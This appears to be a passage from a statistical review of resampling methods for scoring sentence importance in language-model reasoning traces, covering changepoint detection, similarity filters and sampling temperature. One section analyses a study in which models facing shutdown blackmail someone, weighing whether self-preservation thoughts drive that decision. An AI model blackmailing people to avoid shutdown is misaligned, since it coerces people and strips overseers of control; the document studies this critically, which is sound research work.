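Pooling helps much less with locating the jump. Moving the cut by one prefix puts only one batch of 50 rollouts in the wrong segment, so only that batch's poor fit lowers the likelihood. In the phone example the log-likelihood drops by about 4 units, which is usually enough to rule out the neighbouring position. For a jump from 45% to 55% it drops by about 1 unit, so the neighbouring positions usually remain candidates however long the segments are. More rollouts at the few candidate prefixes would show where the jump is.

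PELT made 17,310 cuts across the four sets of traces. Of these, 10,061 passed the size test, and 7,563 of those also passed the location test. About a quarter of the large enough jumps therefore got no label because their position was unclear. The median labeled jump was 0.31, and by the method's own probabilities, about 16 of the 7,563 are really changes of 0.1 or less. The labels are therefore a cautious list of large, sudden changes, and an unlabeled step may still matter.

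### Power and false alarms in simulated traces

Du and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual step-by-step test on simulated series, with lengths and rates taken from their real data. Some series were flat and others contained a single jump. A method succeeded only if it labelled exactly the step with the jump. To make the comparison fair, they had the step-by-step test also look for changes larger than 0.1, rather than any change. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and the smallest with it on.

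| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Labels a step in a flat trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint procedure | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Step-by-step test | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Step-by-step test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

The step-by-step test is worse in both respects. It misses more than half of the 20-point jumps and mislabels at least one in seven flat traces. If its threshold is loosened until it finds as many jumps as the changepoint procedure, it mislabels around half of the flat traces. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction solves the false-alarm problem, but the corrected test finds almost no jumps. Even when Du and colleagues allowed a false-discovery rate of 50%, the corrected test did not match the changepoint procedure for jumps of 0.2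 or smaller.

The changepoint procedure also performed well on series where every step shifted the rate by 0.05, a real change but too small to count. It labelled a step in only 0.22% of these series.

These power figures come from favourable conditions, because a flat series with one jump is what the procedure assumes. A trace with several jumps has shorter segments, so there are fewer rollouts to pool in each. Even under favourable conditions, the procedure misses about half of the 15-point jumps and a quarter of the 20-point jumps, so it could easily leave a sentence like the one in the phone example unlabelled.

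### Split-half replication on real traces

Nobody knows which steps a method should select in a real trace, but one can check whether its results recur. Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 rollouts at each prefix into two halves of 25. They ran each method on the first half, recalibrating the changepoint penalty for the smaller batches, and then used the second half to re-evaluate the selected steps by that method's criterion. The table shows results for the chance of reaching the base trace's final answer. "Effect retained" is the size of the effect in the second half as a share of its size in the first.

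| Model | Changepoint labels that replicate | Step-by-step flags that replicate | Effect retained, changepoint | Effect retained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.9% | 30.3% | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 28.9% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 26.9% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 97.1% | 10.3% | 0.96 | 0.15 |

Including the results for reaching the *correct* answer, 97–99% of changepoint labels replicate, compared with 10–36% of step-by-step flags. The flags replicate least often on thinking traces, which have the most steps.

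The gap in replication rates somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods. The changepoint criterion can pool many batches in the second half, whereas the step-by-step test has only 25 rollouts on each side. With so few rollouts, a standard test would miss a real jump from 35% to 65% about 40% of the time, so some of the flags that failed to replicate were probably real.

The direction of the change is better evidence, because it doesn't have to pass a significance test. Changepoint labels kept their sign in the second half more than 98% of the time, and step-by-step flags did so 51–69% of the time. Pure noise would keep its sign half the time. If real effects always keep theirs, the step-by-step figures imply that only about 2–38% of the flagged steps had a real effect. In thinking mode, flagged steps also kept on average only 15% of their apparent effect, as expected from selection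 bias when most flags are noise.

The two methods agree on the strongest cases. Between 86% and 93% of consequential steps have a flag from the step-by-step test on the same step or an adjacent one. But the uncorrected test flags three to ten times as many steps as the changepoint procedure labels, and most of its flags are far from any consequential step. In the smallest model's non-thinking traces, Du and colleagues counted the flags inside segments the changepoint procedure treats as flat. There were 1.17 times as many as in a simulation of pure noise, so chance alone would produce about 85% of them.

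The very top of a ranking by raw scores is more trustworthy than the flags as a whole. To estimate how well any model could predict importance from a step's text, Du and colleagues ranked steps by their raw advantage in one half of the rollouts and compared the ranking with changepoint labels from the other half. For the smallest model with thinking mode off, between 56% and 72% of the top 0.5% of steps had a label, compared with only about 2% of all steps. Still, more than a quarter of these top steps had no label.

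A high replication rate means that the labels don't depend on luck with the rollouts, but they could still be wrong. Both halves come from the same base trace and rely on the same assumption about constant rates, so an error caused by that assumption would probably appear in both.

### Gradual changes and brief ones

The main danger is that an analyst who reads only the labels will attribute a gradual change to a single step. Du and colleagues simulated traces in which the rate rose evenly over several steps, so that no single step was responsible. The procedure still labelled a step as consequential in 81% of traces when the rise took five steps and in 67% when it took ten.

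It is less clear how common such ramps are in real traces. Du and colleagues tested every segment of at least five steps for a trend, and 10.6–15.2% of them had one, compared with the 5% expected by chance. So some supposedly flat segments do drift. To look for ramps directly, they halved the penalty and searched for staircases, meaning two or more consecutive small jumps in the same direction. For the base trace's final answer, these appeared in 4.2–13.0% of traces, most often in thinking mode. Du and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the problem, which seems too optimistic because their search counts only jumps smaller than 0.1. It would miss a steep ramp that the algorithm fits with one or two larger jumps.

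Other evidence suggests that change can be gradual. In 59% of the thinking-mode traces that end in a wrong answer, no single step accounts for half of the rise in that answer's probability, although the rise may still consist of several jumps. Macar and colleagues also found that a hint in the prompt can sway a model gradually. If an argument depends on a label, the analyst should therefore plot the rates around it, preferably with extra rollouts, to check whether the change happens at one step.

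The procedure can miss brief changes. If the rate moves to a new level for three to five steps and then returns, the procedure labels both shifts about 99% of the time, which is reasonable because both are real. But if the rate returns after a single step, the procedure never labels either shift, because a segment must contain at least two prefixes. This rule keeps a single unlucky batch from being labeled as a change.

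The same rule also misses real effects that last only one sentence. In the phone example, the model might write that it can't check the user's right to the phone and then, in the next sentence, decide to take the user's word for it. The first sentence would raise the refusal rate, the second would lower it, and neither would get a label. Du and colleagues report that such spikes are rare in their data, with a count below 0.5% of the number of consequential steps. However, their steps often contain several sentences, so a doubt and its dismissal may fall within the same step, and an analysis by sentence could find more spikes.

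The tests also cover a narrow range of models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The results barely differ between the three model sizes, but several results changed noticeably in thinking mode. Larger reasoning models might also give different results, especially if their traces contain more gradual changes.

### Agreement with attention measures

Resampling scores can also be tested against measures that don't use rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues made two such comparisons and found weak correlations in both. In their attention-blocking experiment, the average correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect effects are less likely to interfere.

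The other comparison used attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues call heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences receiver heads. Sentences that got more attention from these heads also tended to have larger resampling effects on later sentences. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces and averaged 0.22.

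Noise in the resampling scores would lower both figures. A standard formula from measurement theory, which is only approximate for rank correlations, gives the size of the reduction:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, where a measure's reliability is the correlation between two repeats of it. If resampling scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the attention measure had no noise, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.28. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability of the resampling scores would have to be 0.16, and scores that noisy would be little use for ranking sentences.

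*Thought Anchors* does not report a reliability estimate for its sentence scores. Its split-half correlation of 0.67, which is easy to mistake for one, measures whether the attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences in one half of the problems also do so in the other half. This calculation does not use rollouts.

Rollout noise is probably not the main reason for the weak agreement. Bogdan and colleagues also compared the two attention measures with each other and found an average correlation of only 0.19, even though both are calculated from a fixed text without random sampling. The simplest explanation is that all three methods measure different things. In that case, the correlations are weak evidence of how reliable resampling scores are, and repeating the resampling is a much better test.

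### Making better use of rollouts

If neighbouring prefixes mostly repeat the same information, an analyst should need fewer rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues reported in 2024 that 10 to 20 rollouts gave nearly the same number of changepoints per trace as 30. This only partly supports using fewer rollouts, because two analyses can find the same number of changepoints in different places.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues smooth the estimates more carefully. They first divide the trace into segments with PELT. Within each segment they average the counts from nearby prefixes, giving closer ones more weight so that the estimate can follow a slow drift. They compared the smoothed estimates with a reference based on 200 continuations per likely token. For the reasoning model in the study, which they resampled at every sentence, smoothing 5 rollouts brought the estimates as close to the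 reference as 4.9 times as many rollouts would have. The factor fell to 3.1 with 30 rollouts and 1.1 with 100. Smoothing therefore seems to help most when there are few rollouts, although noise in the reference may hide part of the gain at 100.

These averages also come mostly from the flat parts of traces, while analysts usually care about the jumps. Smoothing improved the estimates near jumps of at least 0.10, gave no advantage near jumps of at least 0.15, and made the estimates slightly worse near jumps of at least 0.20. On the two questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time. Smoothing is therefore useful for showing the general course of a trace, but raw counts from new rollouts are better for reporting the size of a large jump.

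The software also needs checking, because Bigelow and colleagues found that ruptures, a popular library for changepoint analysis, can replace a custom cost function with a least-squares one without warning. This happens if the programmer has not set up the custom function in a particular way, and the program still returns changepoints. The substitution made little difference to the accuracy of their smoothed estimates, but it considerably changed the number of segments, which matters to anyone who uses the changepoints themselves.

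A simpler way to reduce computation is to resample only at every fourth or eighth position. This adds little error in flat stretches. Near the jumps, however, Bigelow and colleagues found that the average error with 30 continuations rose from 0.067 at a spacing of four tokens to 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at sixteen. The error hardly grew at wider spacings because the method had already effectively missed the jump.

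The obvious next step is to use the first results to choose where to sample next. Bigelow, Holtzman and their co-authors proposed this in 2024, and *Forking Fast* still lists it as future work. Researchers who train reasoning models already use related methods. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a system that starts with a few rollouts from each prefix, groups them by their pattern of reasoning, and adds more where the estimated chance of success is uncertain. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole training prompts, using a small pilot batch for each prompt to decide how to divide the remaining rollouts.

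Neither method was designed to score sentences, and using either one unchanged would waste rollouts. An estimated rate is most uncertain near 50%, so a rule that samples where uncertainty is highest would use many rollouts on a long flat stretch at 50%, where no sentence matters. A rule for scoring sentences should instead sample where the rate appears to differ between prefixes.

For a trace of 144 sentences, an analyst could generate 100 rollouts at every eighth boundary, about 1,900 rollouts in total. If the rate changes between two of these boundaries, halving the interval three times, with 100 rollouts at each midpoint, narrows the change down to one sentence. Then 800 new rollouts around that sentence measure its effect without selection bias. The total is about 3,000 rollouts, compared with 14,400 for a full pass, though each additional change would require more. The search can follow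 the wrong half of an interval because of sampling noise, and it would miss any change that begins and ends between two of the first boundaries, such as a doubt raised and dismissed within a few sentences.

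## How the test for sentence similarity changes the scores

Counterfactual importance excludes rollouts whose replacement sentence means the same as the original. With 100 rollouts at each of 144 boundaries, checking one trace takes 14,400 comparisons, so a program has to make them. Generating more rollouts doesn't correct the program's mistakes.

### Embeddings and the median threshold

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence. A neural network produces it, after training that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Bogdan and colleagues used a small network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each sentence into 384 numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

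$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have nothing in common.

Networks scale similarity differently, so a threshold of 0.8 can be strict for one and lax for another. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. set the threshold at the median, which makes it independent of the network's scale but also counts half of all replacements as different regardless of their meaning.

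A median cutoff can be too loose in one dataset and too strict in another, even if the embedding rates every restatement as more similar to the original than every real alternative. If 70% of the replacements are restatements, the median falls among them, and 20 of every 50 replacements that pass the filter are restatements. If only 20% are restatements, the median falls among the real alternatives, and 30 of every 80 real alternatives fail. Those 30 are the ones most like the original. The median also changes with anything that affects how varied the replacements are, such as the sampling temperature.

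A more serious problem is that embeddings mostly capture what a sentence is about. In one math problem from *Thought Anchors*, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In the base trace, it counts 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and ends with 89 instead of 90. If a replacement sentence gave the correct count, the model would probably get the right answer. But the two sentences would have almost identical embeddings, so the filter would very likely discard the replacement that shows why the original sentence mattered.

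*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured this weakness on answers to factual questions. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, such as by replacing Paris with Madrid. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.91. Similarities based on a language model's internal states did little better, averaging 0.87 on contradictory sentences that end in the same words. These pairs were built to be difficult, and reasoning sentences may behave differently, but negation would probably cause the same trouble. "I can verify that the user has a right to this phone" shares nearly every word with "I can't verify that the user has a right to this phone", yet the two should have opposite effects on a model.

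The similarity test could affect the main conclusion of *Thought Anchors*, that planning and backtracking sentences matter more than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations produce fewer "different" replacements than plans do, which they explain by saying that the earlier text largely determines the calculation. That is probably true, but an embedding would also treat many calculations with different results as similar. Excluding these would lower the scores of calculations if a changed result often changes the answer. However, KL scores are inflated when there are few effective rollouts, which raises the scores of calculations. One could find out which bias is larger by recalculating the scores with a rule that treats any two sentences with different numbers as different.

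The informal follow-up to *Thought Anchors* also compared embeddings from a sentence model with embeddings taken directly from the reasoning models' tokenizers, using a threshold of 0.8 for both. For sentences that state the final answer, similarities varied more with the tokenizer embeddings. The comparison covers one MATH problem with 12 rollouts, which the filter divides into two groups. Even with an equal split, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of up to 0.29, so the experiment can't show which embedding gives better scores.

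### Entailment tests and language-model judges

Sentences can also be compared by grouping them by meaning, a method used in research on detecting made-up answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely they spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing.

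These methods group the answers using a test from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which counts two sentences as equivalent if each implies the other. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained on pairs of human-written sentences, classifies both directions. "The user can't prove ownership" and "There is no proof that the user owns it" should pass. "The user can't prove ownership" and "The user can't prove ownership, so this may be theft" should fail, because the second implies the first but the first doesn't imply the second.

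An entailment test should catch the changed numbers and negations that embeddings miss, but it tends to be too strict. Hoche and colleagues found an average NLI score of only 0.29 for pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France. Used as a semantic filter, such a test would count many restatements as different, particularly in a chain of thought, where the model may express a doubt in four words in one rollout and thirty in the next.

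*Semantic Uncertainty* also acknowledges that the test is slightly "soft". Sentence A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C, so the groups can depend on the order in which sentences are compared. This matters less for counterfactual importance, which compares each replacement only with the original sentence, than for sorting sentences from many traces into groups.

A third option is to ask a language model whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports error rates for one such judge on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. When pairs rated at least 0.80 out of 1 were counted as equivalent, the judge classified 82% of pairs correctly. It found 57% of the equivalent pairs, and 64% of the pairs it called equivalent actually were. These figures imply that about a quarter of the pairs were equivalent, so always answering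 "different" would have been right about 75% of the time.

Accepting only the judge's most confident "yes" answers raised the precision to about 92%, with two false positives. That implies only about 25 accepted pairs, and all other equivalent pairs would count as different. A semantic filter has to catch nearly all equivalent pairs, though this stricter rule may suit someone who needs only a few reliable paraphrases.

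Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, giving it the question together with each answer. Replacing standard comparisons with this encoder improved the detection of unreliable answers in 120 of 126 settings. An equivalent for reasoning traces would take the prefix as input along with each sentence, which should help with sentences like "So the other option is better", whose meaning depends on what came before. But it would need training data from reasoning traces, and the correctness of the final answer couldn't serve as the label, because two very different steps can both lead to the right answer.

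None of these error rates was measured on reasoning sentences. An analyst can estimate the filter's reliability on such sentences with little effort by having two people label a few hundred pairs from the traces under study, including many near the threshold, and reporting how often the filter agrees with them.

### How the filtered and unfiltered scores relate

Let $q$ be the chance of the outcome after the original sentence, and $d$ the chance after a sentence with a different meaning, so that $q-d$ is the filtered difference. The leave-one-out formula of Du and colleagues counts only exact repeats, but the same algebra works for paraphrases. Suppose that a share $s$ of the replacements restate the original and have the same effect as it. The rate before the sentence is then a mixture:

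$$V = s\,q + (1-s)\,d$$

Subtracting this from $q$ gives the unfiltered advantage:

$$A = q - V = (1-s)(q-d)$$

For small changes, the unfiltered KL score is about $(1-s)^2$ times the filtered one, where $s$ is the share of replacements that are restatements. The unfiltered score is about a quarter of the filtered one if half of the replacements are restatements, and about a hundredth if 90% are. Bogdan and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that the relationship varied greatly between sentences. The formula predicts this variation because $s$ also differs between sentences.

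Du and colleagues object that the filter has high variance when the model writes almost the same sentence every time, because few effective rollouts remain. Suppose $s$ is 0.9, the true difference is 0.3, and there are 100 rollouts on each side of the sentence. The filter leaves 10 effective rollouts. With rates near 50%, the filtered estimate averages 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.17, while the unfiltered estimate averages 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.07.

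The filtered estimate does have more than twice the error, as Du and colleagues suggest. But it is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the unfiltered estimate only 0.4. When the filter makes no mistakes, the ratio between these two figures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-s)(2-s)}}$$

This is 1.6 for $s = 0.5$ and 4.3 for $s = 0.9$, and never less than 1. Restatements add random error to the "before" rate but no information about the alternatives. To detect the effect with 80% probability, the filtered comparison needs about 240 rollouts on each side, of which about 24 on the "before" side pass the filter. The unfiltered comparison needs about 4,400 on each side. Variance is therefore a poor reason to prefer unfiltered scores when testing whether a sentence's content matters.

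A filtered score from 100 rollouts is unreliable when nearly all of the replacement sentences restate the original. If the share of restatements, $s$, is 0.99, only one rollout passes the filter on average. The analyst can get more without running every rollout in full, because the filter depends only on the replacement sentence. They can generate 1,000 replacement sentences and continue only from those that pass. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces average about 29 tokens, so generating 1,000 replacements takes about as many tokens as 14 full rollouts from the middle of a trace.

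Ten effective rollouts also give a poor picture of the alternatives. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that ten samples will probably miss at least one kind of answer if there are more than four kinds, assuming a few are common and the rest rare. This doesn't bias the filtered rate, but an analyst can't assume that ten alternatives cover everything the model might have written.

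The better argument for the unfiltered score is that it measures how much seeing the sentence changes the forecast. In the example, the model writes some version of the sentence 90% of the time, so seeing it changes the forecast by only 3 points. Du and colleagues want this number, whereas someone deciding whether to block a thought needs the filtered score of 30 points. If a paper reports both scores and $s$, readers can tell whether a low unfiltered score means that the content has little effect or that the model was nearly certain to write it.

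### What filter mistakes do to the estimate

These calculations assume a perfect filter. If restatements pass as different, they move the filtered difference back towards the unfiltered one. The table uses the error rates of the judge in *Guarding the Meaning*, which misclassified about 43% of equivalent pairs as different and about 10% of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent. Every row assumes a true difference of 0.30 and 100 rollouts from before the sentence.

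| Share of restatements | Unfiltered advantage | Effective rollouts, perfect filter | Effective rollouts, imperfect filter | Filtered difference, imperfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 80 | 80 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 50 | 66 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 10 | 48 | 0.06 |

The filter works tolerably well when restatements are rare but fails when they are common, which is when it is most needed. If 90% of resampled sentences are restatements, those that pass the filter outnumber the real alternatives by four to one, and a difference of 30 points shrinks to 6. This failure is easy to overlook because the sample still seems large enough. Bogdan and colleagues warn about scores from fewer than ten effective rollouts, but here there are 48, most of which contain restatements that the filter missed.

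If the filter rejects real alternatives at random, it only makes the sample smaller. But it biases the score if the rejected alternatives have something in common that affects the outcome, such as a changed number.

Comparing the rejected rollouts with those generated just after the original sentence tests the filter without extra computation. If the rejected sentences restate the original and have the same effect, both groups should reach a given answer about equally often. In the example with 90 rejected rollouts and 100 "after" rollouts, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 20 points would suggest that the filter has grouped together sentences with different effects. This check doesn't detect restatements that the filter accepted as different, so when a paper singles out a sentence as pivotal, someone should also read the accepted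 replacements.

### Removing a thought from the rest of the trace

A thought the filter removes can return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues use a *resilience* score to measure how hard a thought is to remove.

1. Cut the trace at the chosen sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above the median, add one to the score, cut the text at that sentence, and generate a new continuation from there.
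4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

In the blackmail scenario, where the model faces a shutdown, statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any type of sentence in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds on average, but even this means that the thought often returned. If its probability of returning is the same in every round, that probability is 50% for an average of one round and 80% for an average of four.

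The score also depends on how much text follows the sentence. If an unrelated sentence has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, a continuation of 50 sentences has about a 64% chance of containing at least one false match. Sentences early in a trace can therefore seem more resilient than those near the end.

Counterfactual++ importance requires the replacement sentence and every sentence after it to differ from the original. The ordinary counterfactual scores were nearly the same for all types of sentence, but under the stricter rule, sentences that form a plan scored higher than the rest, while sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision to blackmail comes from spotting leverage and making plans, and that statements about survival are mostly rationalizations after the fact.

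One problem with this rule is that it selects rollouts by what happens late in them, when the model may already have decided what to do. Suppose a sentence that plans the blackmail has no effect, and 60% of rollouts end in blackmail with or without it. A model that is about to blackmail someone will usually write down a plan first, so say the plan reappears in 90% of the blackmail rollouts and 10% of the others. The rule discards rollouts that repeat the plan, so out of 100 it keeps 6 that end in blackmail and 36 that don't. The blackmail rate among those is 14%, so the sentence seems to raise the rate by 46 percentage points and gets a score of about 0.45.

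Statisticians call this mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which is one that occurs after the intervention and may share causes with the outcome. It is most likely to affect planning sentences, because a plan to blackmail resembles the blackmail. Macar and colleagues' sentence types include the text of emails, and a draft of a threatening email may count as a return of the plan. Some of planning's high score could therefore come from the selection rule.

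The size of the bias depends on how the rollouts were made. Discarding every finished rollout that contains the thought gives the full bias. The resilience procedure is better, because it keeps the text up to the point where the thought returns and resamples only what follows. If it always restarted at the first return, a model already heading for blackmail would stay on course but be unable to state the plan. The result would fairly estimate what happens when something prevents the model from writing the thought. Macar and colleagues take their rollouts from this procedure, which should reduce the bias. But the published version restarts at the *closest* match, so an earlier, weaker match can stay in the text. Rollouts must then pass a further check that the thought is absent, which brings some selection back, as does dropping cases where the thought is still there after the last round.

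### How to read the self-preservation scores

The selection bias probably doesn't explain why self-preservation sentences scored so low. If rollouts that end in blackmail mention survival more often, then keeping only rollouts that don't mention it would favour harmless endings and make these sentences look more important.

Two other features of the method could make sentences about survival look less important. First, the rule covers only text after the cut. If the model writes that it must survive in sentence 5 and again in sentence 20, the score for sentence 20 comes from rollouts that still contain sentence 5. Only the score for the first mention tests what happens when the thought is left out of the trace, and even then the prompt still tells the model about the shutdown. Second, the embedding may not distinguish accepting a thought from rejecting it. "My survival should not come first"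 is close to "My survival comes first", so the rule could drop rollouts in which the model considers survival and decides against it. Those rollouts would tend to end harmlessly, so losing them would make the "before" group look more like the "after" group.

The scores are also surprisingly small for KL estimates. With 100 rollouts on each side, noise alone would produce an average estimate of about 0.01 for two outcomes, and about 0.05 if all six response types in the blackmail study occur. With two outcomes, reducing the noise to 0.003 would take about 330 rollouts on each side, and reducing it to 0.001 would take 1,000. The strict rule leaves fewer than 100 of the original rollouts, so the noise should be even higher.

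The low average has several possible explanations. Macar and colleagues may have pooled rollouts from many sentences before comparing them, or used smoothing that makes the two distributions more similar. Many of the sentences may also come at points where the outcome was almost certain. Every base trace in the study ends in blackmail, and when all rollouts in both distributions do too, the score is exactly zero. In that case, the low average would partly reflect where the sentences occur in the trace, and the same sentences might matter more if they came earlier.

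Macar and colleagues attribute the uniformity of the ordinary scores to the model's tendency to restate thoughts that the analyst has removed, but noise could also explain it. With 50 effective rollouts before the sentence, 100 after it and six possible outcomes, noise alone adds about 0.075 to the score of every type of sentence, which could hide moderate differences between types. Noise that large is hard to reconcile with the much lower scores under the stricter rule, unless the two calculations differ in more than the filter.

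Taken at face value, a KL score of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points when the blackmail rate is near 50%. Noise can only have inflated such an average, so large typical effects are unlikely at the points where these sentences occurred. Macar and colleagues also found almost no effect when they inserted self-preservation statements into traces. Together, these results are decent evidence that one more sentence about survival rarely changes the decision, but much weaker evidence that concern for survival plays no part in it. Macar and colleagues also say that the finding is not definitive. Their code is public, so others could repeat the calculation using only the first self-preservation sentence in each trace and compare the result with scores from shuffled rollouts.

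## How sampling temperature changes the scores

The analyst sets temperature and top-p to control how randomly the model writes, which affects how often a replacement sentence restates the original. Both settings affect what a resampling score measures as well as how noisy it is.

### What the settings do to one choice

Suppose a model has three options for its next token, with probabilities of 78%, 15% and 7% at temperature 1. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the probabilities become about 92%, 6% and 2%. Top-p then applies to these new probabilities. The first two add up to more than 95%, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the third option.

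| Temperature | Probabilities before top-p | Probabilities after top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65.2%, 21.7%, 13.1% | unchanged |
| 1.0 | 78%, 15%, 7% | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 88.7%, 8.4%, 2.8% | 91.3%, 8.7%, 0% |
| 0.6 | 92.4%, 5.9%, 1.7% | 94.0%, 6.0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 95.7%, 3.5%, 0.8% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, only one option is left, so every rollout takes it. Two studies that both report a top-p of 0.95 may therefore exclude different tokens if their temperatures differ.

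### Why scores at two temperatures differ

Du and colleagues define advantage as a difference between expected rewards under the model's own sampling policy, which is the set of probabilities used to draw each token. Changing the temperature changes this policy, so each temperature has its own true scores. If the true scores at two temperatures differ, running more rollouts makes the difference clearer rather than removing it.

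Temperature affects a rollout twice, first when the model draws a replacement sentence and again when it finishes the trace. Bogdan and colleagues used the same temperature for both steps, as other published protocols do, but an analyst can set them separately. The unfiltered advantage is $A = (1-s)(q-d)$. The share of restatements, $s$, depends on the replacement temperature, and the outcome rate after the original sentence, $q$, depends on the finishing temperature. The outcome rate after a different sentence, $d$, depends on both.

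Suppose that the three options above are whole sentences in another example for the phone request. The base trace contains the first sentence, which expresses doubt about the user's right to the phone, and 60% of rollouts after it end in a refusal. The second expresses sympathy for the user's loss, and 30% of rollouts after it end in a refusal. The third warns that unlocking the phone may be illegal, and 90% of rollouts after it end in a refusal.

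If only the replacement temperature changes, these three rates stay the same. At 1.0, the refusal rate after a different sentence is 49%, so the filtered difference is 11 points. At 0.6 with top-p, the model never writes the legal warning, and the difference grows to 30 points. The unfiltered advantage meanwhile falls from 2.4 points to 1.8, because the model now restates the doubt 94% of the time. (A real sentence takes a few dozen draws rather than one, so the probabilities can shift even more.)

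Raising the replacement temperature alone can give an analyst more effective rollouts, but it can also distort the estimate. In the same example, 22 of 100 rollouts pass the filter at a replacement temperature of 1.0, and only 6 pass at 0.6. The extra rollouts at 1.0 include an alternative that the model never writes at its normal settings, and the estimate falls from 30 points to 11.

Changing only the finishing temperature can also raise or lower the score. For example, suppose refusal depends on a single later choice and top-p is not used. If the sentence raises refusals from 40% to 60% at temperature 1, it raises them from 34% to 66% at 0.6, so its effect grows from 20 to 33 percentage points. If it raises them from 75% to 95% at temperature 1, it raises them from 86% to 99% at 0.6, so its effect shrinks from 20 to 13 points.

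Varying the replacement temperature and the finishing temperature separately would show where a sentence's score comes from. A score that changes with the replacement temperature depends on which alternatives the model generates, while one that changes with the finishing temperature depends on how consistently the model follows what it has already written. Varying the replacement temperature takes less compute, because the analyst can reuse the rollouts that start after the original sentence, which contain no replacement.

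The temperature of the base trace also affects which sentences there are to score. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes a search for pivotal tokens that starts from a greedy base trace and samples continuations from it at temperature 0.7. Restatements should be common in a greedy trace, because the model always takes the most likely token. Sampling the base trace at a higher temperature than the rollouts is worse. If the base trace is sampled at temperature 1 and the rollouts at 0.6, the base trace may contain sentences that the model would not write at 0.6. Those sentences are off-policy, so their scores measure how the model responds to text unlike its own.

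### Too few alternatives or too many mistakes

At a temperature of zero, every rollout from a prefix is the same, apart from small hardware effects, so there is no distribution to compare. At an extremely high temperature, the model writes random tokens and no sentence matters. Importance scores are only meaningful between these extremes. Within that range, lowering the temperature makes the model write fewer distinct alternatives, but it also makes the model follow each one more consistently, which can sharpen the differences between them.

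High temperatures cause harm mostly at tokens where one option is far more likely than the rest. If the model is choosing between two tokens and one has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, it picks the other once in 1,000 draws on average. If half of the 4,200 tokens in an average trace from Bogdan and colleagues were like this, the model would pick the unlikely token about twice per trace at temperature 1, about 21 times per trace at 1.5, and about once in 50 traces at 0.6. Some of these picks are harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. A top-p of 0.95 would remove the unlikely token at all three temperatures, which helps explain how Du and colleagues could sample at 1.0 without such harm.

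Experiments support this division between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy, or spread, of Qwen3-8B's probabilities at each of over a million tokens it wrote for competition problems. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that one option had nearly all the probability. The researchers then set one temperature for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens, while raising it did more harm at the rest, where it could make the model write nonsense.

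*ReSET* (2026) reports a partly different pattern in a model that stores its numbers at low precision. Lowering the temperature at low-entropy tokens consistently improved accuracy, while changing it at high-entropy tokens had little effect. Both results suggest that random draws at near-certain tokens are mostly harmful.

However, not every high-entropy token is pivotal. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* gives the example of a model that assigns substantial probability to both "company" and "company's", where either choice leads to the same result.

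If low temperatures suppress useful alternatives and high ones cause mistakes, variety should be most useful at a middle temperature. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model attempted 120 competition problems 256 times each, and solved 58.3% of them at least once at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. This is weak support, because the largest gap is about four problems.

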